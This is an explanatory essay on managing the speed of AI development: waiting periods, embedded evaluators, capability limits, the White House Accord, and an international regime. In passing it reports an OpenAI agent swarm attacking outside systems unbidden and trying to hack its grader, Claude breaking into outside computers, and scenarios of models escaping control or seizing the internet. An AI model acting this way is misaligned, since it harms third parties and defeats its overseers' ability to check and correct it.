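# Gradual pacing or an international regime: how the speed of AI-driven change should be managed

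## What is being slowed, and who could set the speed

Managing the speed of AI-driven change means deciding how fast companies should build and release more capable artificial intelligence (AI), how fast the rest of the economy should adopt it, and who should make these decisions. Some people want companies and national governments to hold AI to a pace that institutions can manage, much as earlier technologies spread over decades. Others think that only an international body with authority over AI development, and perhaps over its taxation, can set the pace. A third group thinks that both plans would delay benefits worth more than the harm avoided.

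Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Training and running these models requires compute, meaning chips and processing time. Pacing means deliberately limiting the rate of AI development, release or adoption without stopping it. A pause halts some or all AI development, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. People often confuse the two, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, distinguishes them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He describes it as companies taking enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders confirming that they have done so.

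### Three speeds

AI-driven change has three speeds, and a policy can slow one without affecting the others. Improvement is how fast the best models become more capable, whether or not anyone outside the companies that build them can use them. Release is how fast companies make models available to customers. Adoption is how fast firms and households start using the technology, which depends as much on budgets, training, law and habit as on what AI labs do.

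Improvement, release and adoption moved at different speeds at Google in 2026. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, stated in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that it saw no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development, so by the company's own account improvement was running at about its usual rate. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, a sharp change from its earlier pace, according to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. Adoption, measured by revenue, trailed the company's spending. DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, told a conference in Berkeley that AI revenue could not yet support the industry's capital spending, as 鲍 reported in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Google alone was spending about $200 billion in 2026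 on data centers and related equipment.

Adoption can lag behind such sums and still be fast. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the frontier companies' revenue growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in the first months of 2026. Part of that increase comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Total growth would therefore speed up even if neither company's growth did. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold, the total grows about 4.2-fold in a year when Anthropic starts with a tenth of the revenue, and about 6.8-fold when it starts with half. Revenue is also a rough proxy for adoption, since a firm may pay for a model long before it reorganises any work around it.

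A limit can easily slow the wrong process. If a government delays the release of a model, the company can still use it internally to write code and run experiments for the next one, so improvement continues out of public view. A tax on automation might slow adoption in offices and warehouses while AI laboratories continue as before.

### How fast the frontier is moving

The question became urgent in 2026 because evidence mounted that AI was speeding up its own development. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build more capable successors, which then do the same. In its modest form, models help researchers design, train and debug new models, which already happens. In its most extreme form, a model would redesign its whole architecture and develop new models independently, in a continuing loop. According to 鲍, Sekhon told the Berkeley audience that current technology was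 nowhere near that stage, and compared today's practice to using steam engines to make the next generation of steam engines. But Sekhon called recursive self-improvement the core investment case behind the industry's spending. Two other speakers, Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI, expected it in 2027 or 2028.

The most detailed outside measurement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified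 tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a rate near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. METR found that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The past year therefore brought roughly two years' worth of progress at the old rate, though this does not mean that the models are twice as capable. Other ways of analysing the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestions that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests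 than its rivals' are.

METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was more confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. This is a problem for any plan to set the pace by counting chips, because an inspector who watched only the growth of compute would have missed this acceleration. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Still, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

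It is harder than usual to judge how far to trust the estimate. METR disclosed that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could accelerate other developers, which is a fair reason, but the public has to take METR's word. METR took no payment for the work, which makes its word easier to trust. The tests are also a weakness, because Anthropic's models are nearing the top of many of them and the link between scores and messier real-world work is uncertain. The direction of the finding seems sound to me only in the sense that almost every version of the analysis points the same way, but the size could easily be wrong by half.

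METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, which suggests that a company can be well placed to measure its own speed and still interpret the results generously.

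Google DeepMind's October finding points the other way, and much of its meaning depends on the words "end-to-end". The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* also finds that AI is automating some components of the research while humans remain involved. Automating a component may not shorten the whole job much. If a tenth of the work becomes ten times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job goes about 1.1 times as fast. If half the work speeds up that much, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast.

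Then, in an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true. AI may be contributing a good deal while other sources of progress weaken, or the company may have seen more by late November than it had in October. But DeepMind was assessing itself both times, and neither it nor METR gives a rate for the whole industry.

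### From a pause letter to calls for pacing

The first widely noticed call to slow down came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The leading laboratories kept training. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, and nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time.

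On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a joint statement on pacing AI development. Stan (2026) counted 1,134 names at launch in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The list under *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) later grew to 1,171, and it includes Amodei, Sekhon and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, so that the option to buy time would exist, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

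In September, Amodei called for slowing the pace of frontier development, citing recursive self-improvement and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Al Jazeera reported on November 23 that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. In early December, US Senator Bernie Sanders again urged a pause and a ban on superintelligent AI, Newsweek reported.

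### Who could set the pace

These appeals were addressed to different actors, each with a different reach. A company can change its own training runs and release dates immediately, without anyone's consent, but it cannot bind a rival. A national government can bind every company under its jurisdiction. It can also permit cooperation that companies may not be free to arrange among themselves. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support. A group of allied states can cover more of the frontier while leaving out the countries it trusts least. A worldwide body could in principle cover everyone, if the states with the strongest AI industries joined and let it check on them.

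An international regime is a set of agreed rules among states, usually with a body that sets standards, inspects or enforces. "Gradual" describes a rate of change, and a regime is an authority that could slow that rate or raise it. Change can therefore be gradual or fast, with or without a regime, and each of these four combinations matches a real proposal or policy.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a national law to slow AI development, with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to build the next one. *Pacing the Frontier* requested an international effort toward slowing development, although it addressed a single government and did not say when anyone should use the tools for doing so. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that laboratories would voluntarily begin designing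 the mechanisms before the US government got involved.

China's stated position is to develop AI quickly and set its own pace. White reports that after Amodei's September essay, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused US organizations of "fearmongering" and said that China had no plans to slow its AI development. But Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, described AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party.

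The closest example of an approach that is both fast and international is President Xi Jinping's plan for a shared cloud platform to support AI development and model training for the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. It is a weak example because the platform may help its members move faster but gives no one the authority to set the pace.

Some people take different positions on the speed of AI development and the speed of its adoption. In September, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent safety evaluators for frontier companies and, in the same response, called for the industry to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI" across countries and companies. It is coherent to want both closer checks on development and faster adoption.

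## The case for gradual pacing by companies and national governments

People who favour gradual pacing want the benefits of AI, but they think the danger comes mainly from developing it faster than anyone can make the models safe. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later, so he takes the harm of delay seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the chance of disaster is not fixed, but depends on how carefully companies train and guard their models and how well governments supervise them. If that is right, and care takes time, a somewhat slower pace removes much of the risk while delaying only a little of the benefit.

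Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, because the benefits are large, and because he believes companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Slower development would also give the public time to decide what it wants. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He said regulation was about a year behind the technology, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). Legislatures could try to move faster, but slowing development would also close that gap.

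Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase makes a parallel argument for phasing in AI that replaces jobs, such as truck driving, so that displaced workers have time to retrain or retire. In June, Amodei proposed addressing the same problem with wage insurance and with tax credits for firms that keep their staff.

### What the extra time is for

In 2023, Amodei saw no good use for extra time. He compares studying the dangers of that year's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models act as agents, and they sometimes deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can observe these failures and test remedies. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided developers spend it on alignment, the work of making a model behave as they intend.

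Amodei's two reasons for slowing down now are recursive self-improvement and the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked outside systems. The agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them, but they did little damage. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He wants to gain more time than he thinks is left, so the slowdown would have to start almost at once.

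Anthropic has begun moving technical staff from the teams that make models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards. It has moved dozens and is moving over 100 more, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, with its models doing much of the finding. That number means little unless we know how serious the issues were, but the effort supports Amodei's point that there is now useful safety work to do and that current models can help with it.

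It is harder to say whether a year or two would be enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doubts that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks safety needs many years. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he concludes that a slowdown in one country cannot provide them, because the US lead over China is much shorter. Much of the disagreement between gradual pacing and an international regime depends on how much time safety needs, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

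### Evaluators, then agreements

Amodei's September plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among democracies and global coordination. Companies and governments need not take them in strict order, and he expects some to be much harder than others.

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company. Evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. The rest of the plan depends on them, because a company can promise to slow down and then keep using a new model internally, where no customer or regulator would see it. The precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees.

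Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), Sam Altman promised within hours that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have since begun. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had received employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. How much these arrangements reveal will depend on how the companies use those rights. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's November assessment are a reason for caution.

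A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, and evaluators cannot solve that problem. Amodei therefore wants frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He also wants governments to permit the forms of cooperation that are now legally difficult. He argues that companies could then do the safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the US lead. Globally, he asks democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance, while the United States keeps its export controls on China.

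### Five principles for a national law

In November, Amodei proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a link between capability and safety.

The risk assessment rule would require a company to assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security each time it started training the model or using it internally. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents. Anthropic had previously campaigned for such assessments of commercially released models. The new rule would apply earlier, which makes sense if much of the danger now arises before release.

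Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test every frontier model. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to keep them from being arbitrary or secretive. Lifland supports the power but expects every use of it to be contested, because the science of risk assessment is not yet good enough to settle such disputes. He still prefers it to letting companies weigh the risks of their own work.

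The rule on embedded evaluators would require every frontier company to take the step Anthropic took voluntarily, and the speed limit would be a waiting period.

The last principle, which Amodei calls pacing the frontier, sets capability thresholds. A company whose model reached a threshold could not train or deploy it without matching gains in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies can use for AI research. The advantage of a cap is that an inspector can measure compute use. A safety threshold requires someone to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and a company under commercial pressure will usually argue that they are.

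### How a waiting period works

Suppose a company subject to a waiting period finishes training model B, which is much stronger than its previous best, model A. For the next 60 to 90 days, its researchers may not use B to make future models more capable. They keep using A to write code and help run experiments for model C, while the company and its evaluators study B. When the period ends, the researchers can start using B for this work, unless the responsible agency has extended the wait. When the company finishes C, a new waiting period begins.

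A company loses less time than the full length of the wait, because its research continues in the meantime. If B would make research 1.5 times as fast as A does, then 60 days of work with A equals 40 days of work with B, and the company loses only 20 days. If B would make research three times as fast, the company loses 40 days. With a wait of W days, the company loses W × (1 − 1/s) days per model, where s is the speed-up that the new model brings over the old one. The rule therefore causes little delay while each model is a modest improvement, and more when the improvements become large. This suits the purpose of the rule, which Amodei compares to a control rod that limits the speed of the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

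Several details could weaken the waiting requirement. It would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it through a series of small improvements, none of which counts as significant. Companies also keep adjusting a model after its main training run, so a law would have to define when training ends and the wait begins. The embedded evaluators would need to check which model the company's researchers were using.

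The two existing estimates of the delay both come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might accelerate its own development. Lifland found that a 60 to 90 day wait starting in January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumed that the law would cover every incremental improvement, and he stresses that the uncertainty is high. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They point out that 126 days falls well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

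That is a serious shortfall if the model is roughly right. But the two results are not independent evidence, since an error in the shared model would affect both. Amodei's proposal also lets the agency lengthen the wait substantially, and he presents 60 to 90 days only as a starting point. A supporter of gradual pacing could accept the calculation and ask for a six-month wait.

Anthropic's own wait is much shorter. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the acceleration, would delay his two milestones by about two and four weeks. Gould and Bostock estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Olle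 Häggström, a longtime critic of the race to superintelligence, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, scornfully revises the comparison, saying that 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, points to pressure from investors and rivals as a reason Anthropic chose 14 days when Amodei recommends at least 60. Anthropic had listed its shares less than two weeks earlier, and they had already dipped below their initial price. They were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have minded the 14 days. A company that waits alone is at a disadvantage to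 its rivals, while a law would make them wait too. The gap between the two numbers is a fair indication of how limited voluntary pacing is likely to be.

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

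Lifland's modelling suggests that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods until January, so the training run will start from a better design. A company can still lose ground to its rivals by launching six weeks late, even if the field as a whole hardly slows.

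It is also unclear whether Anthropic actually stopped anything. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader, Archimedes, asks whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used the weeks for later stages of training anyway. Another reader replies that using the delay as cover to race ahead would be egregious after such a public statement, and that someone would blow the whistle. RogerDearnaley points to the company's other sacrifices, including moving researchers to safety work. An outsider cannot tell who is right, but an evaluator with employee-like access probably could.

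### Capability limits and the perplexity dispute

On the same day that Amodei published his five principles, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI ability that would rise over time. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

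A capability limit resembles Amodei's thresholds, except that it starts as an agreement among companies. It holds capability at a set level for as long as the safety work requires, whereas a waiting period has a fixed length and doesn't limit how capable models become. A capability limit is closer to what a worried public might want, but it requires a numerical measure of how capable a model is.

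OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words.

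Perplexity has advantages as a measure of AI progress. Ordinary tests stop being informative once models get nearly everything right, as is happening with many of the tests behind METR's estimate, but perplexity can keep falling after that. It also measures the result of training rather than the number of chips used, so it can reflect progress that a chip count would miss. OpenAI had published its own record a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). METR calculated from it that the company's pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

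Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached its perplexity limit could keep making its models more capable.

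A company could game the test simply by choosing which text to use. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which no other company can use for comparison. A shared test would need passages that no company had trained on, and someone would have to keep them secret. A company near its limit would also be tempted to lower its score, which it could do by leaving certain kinds of text out of pretraining and teaching the same material later.

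Kaplan's argument seems stronger to me, at least against using perplexity as the only limit. Perplexity also does not directly measure how a model compares with people, so someone would have to decide which score corresponds to AI that exceeds people by too much. It looks more promising as an early warning. A sudden fall in perplexity could prompt evaluators to investigate, and companies would have less reason to manipulate a number that did not by itself stop them from training.

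### The White House Accord

All these proposals need a government willing to enforce them, and US President Donald Trump's first reaction was hostile. He called the premise of Amodei's September essay a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Grech. Yet on September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

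The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei wrote that it advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the auditor deadline, so the companies may have to hire auditors before the standards exist.

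These commitments provide for inspection but do not limit speed. A company could have an excellent safety team and a diligent auditor and still start using each new model to develop the next one the day it is ready. The Accord does help gradual pacing, because the federal government has now accepted the need for outsiders inside AI companies, which it had not done in September. It is unclear whether a voluntary auditor can make a company act against its wishes.

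### Whether a company should set the pace for everyone

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to an industry designing its own supervision. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He notes that Anthropic was not worried enough to delay selling its shares to the public. He would prefer the government to use its existing powers, for example by having the Federal Trade Commission hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

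Karpf's most persuasive argument is about embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have influence because the law places them in banks and the government can fine the bank. Evaluators who depend on an AI company's goodwill have neither advantage. They also earn far less than the people they evaluate. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects that an evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of that salary, will eventually apply for one. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

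Amodei's November proposals answer part of this. They would make embedded evaluators compulsory and give the government power to block training. They would also hold Anthropic to a stricter rule than its own, since the company waits 14 days and the law would require at least 60. That is hard to reconcile with Karpf's claim that Amodei supports only rules that give Anthropic an advantage, though Karpf was writing before these proposals appeared. METR also said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and a captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet about that. But the problem of pay and careers remains, and a law would do more to solve it if evaluators worked for a public agency, or if the government collected fees from the companies and hired the evaluators itself.

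Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes rules that an industry has shaped to serve itself, often by hindering new competitors. Doescher (2026) makes a commercial version of the charge in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, arguing that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate, the company needs to keep its place among the handful that dominate AI.

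The usual reply is that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small newcomer would not have to pay for audits or observe the waiting periods. This is a good answer for most start-ups, but it works less well for a company that is about to catch up, which would face the full set of rules just as it began to threaten the leaders. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way for companies to avoid sacrificing commercial advantage, and a rule that slows everyone equally tends to keep the current leaders ahead. It may still be a good rule, but a company's interest in it is a reason to read the text closely.

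In October Politico reported on a draft bill it had obtained, which Anthropic had quietly given to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

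The draft was very different from the September essay. The point of pacing is to act before a danger becomes imminent, but the draft would have made the government wait until it was. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft stronger in some ways than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and weaker in others. He did not think it clearly better than passing nothing, given the state laws it would displace.

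Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the company's draft bill translated older proposals into legislative language. He said that the ideas on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). After the backlash, the company said that it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

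Amodei then answered Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed nine Anthropic actions that seemed at odds with the company's message. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei conceded the company could have handled three of them better. One was the draft bill. Another was a letter telling Congress that Claude's break-ins to outside computer systems were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a claim the company later walked back. The third was a comment, made after the White House Accord, that "you can't do safety from second place".

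Amodei still defended a change to Anthropic's safety policy that dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He said the company needed flexibility. Karpf had predicted that voluntary promises would go roughly this way. Amodei countered with choices that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for California's AI safety law, its strict safeguards against biological weapons and its refusal to sell to companies based in China.

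By the end of November, Amodei's public position on state law had moved well away from the draft. He wrote that any federal bill should mainly set minimum standards and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulators would normally want the opposite on both points. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that in December he added that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task. The admission is awkward for a chief executive who was asking Congress to regulate his industry, but it fits his case for outside evaluators, which assumes that a company's assurances are not enough.

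## The case for an international regime

The law Amodei proposes would bind frontier companies in the United States but none in China. Supporters of an international regime think this gap could defeat the law's purpose. A dangerous model can do damage far from the country that allowed its training, and a government that slows its own companies may let a rival take the lead. Many governments also object that a few companies and two powerful states are making decisions for everyone else.

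### Why national limits may fall short

Barbados has no frontier company to regulate, so it can't order safety tests or a waiting period, but a model built elsewhere can still harm people there. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Prime Minister Mia Mottley said in November 2026 that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also said that, as a condition of sale, her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency.

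*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that anyone who builds superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, threatens everyone on Earth. A kill switch would not help against a model that had escaped its developer's control. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of this danger. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and the paper points out that nuclear regulators take strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely. The 10% is an informed guess that nobody can check against past cases, but the argument would still have force if the true figure were 1%.

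Rivalry is the second reason to doubt national limits. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, describe two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. They note that American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

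Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a problem game theorists take from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each hunter could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he expects someone else to leave. The stag represents a frontier that moves slowly enough to be safe, and the hare represents the temporary lead a country gains by racing.

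Suppose, for illustration, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing while the other waits is worth 3, a race between both is worth 2, and waiting while the other races is worth 0. If a country thinks its rival will wait with probability p, waiting is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Waiting is better if p is above two thirds, so an agreement may need only inspectors who can show each side that the other is waiting. But if racing alone is worth 5, racing is better whatever the rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A country would cheat even if it knew its rival was honest, so an agreement needs penalties as well as inspectors.

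The game between the U.S. and Chinese governments depends on whether they fear losing control of AI more than they want to lead in it. China's refusal to slow down and the Trump administration's voluntary Accord give each government little reason to hold back, though either might still accept a slowdown it could trust.

The last argument is fairness. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on November 24 that most states have had little say in the AI that will shape their futures, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). AI models also perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries build their own AI capacity, and some people favor an international tax on AI to pay for such sharing.

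This argument supports an international body but gives little reason to slow adoption. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in a video message to Mottley's summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it needed to spread faster in the global South. A regime could address both concerns by holding back the most capable models while helping poorer countries use existing ones.

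### What an international body could do

Proposals range from a panel that writes reports to an authority that can forbid a company to train a model.

| Main task | Model | Members | Powers | Trigger | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess evidence | UN scientific panel on AI | Independent experts serving all UN states | Publishes findings | A regular schedule of reports | None directly |
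| Certify standards | Civil aviation | States that want access to one another's markets | Audits national regulators; members can refuse trade | A failed audit | Holds companies to the rate at which they can meet the standard |
| Inspect | Nuclear energy | States that accept inspectors | Checks sites and records; reports violations | Undeclared activity or a breach of an agreed limit | Depends on the limit |
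| Build AI jointly | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | States that share the cost | Runs its own laboratory | Members' decisions about the next project | Slower if it replaces national projects, perhaps faster if it adds to them |
| Forbid some development | MIRI draft agreement | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | Bans training and research, tracks chips, punishes violators | A training run above a compute threshold, or banned research | Stops progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades |

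The UN already has the first kind of body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025 with forty expert members. Guterres says it gives all countries the same evidence to work from. Shared evidence could help states agree on where a limit should be, and a country without its own AI experts would no longer have to rely on what the companies tell it. But the panel cannot require anyone to act on its findings. The UN's climate panel has the same weakness, and emissions have kept rising while governments endorsed its reports.

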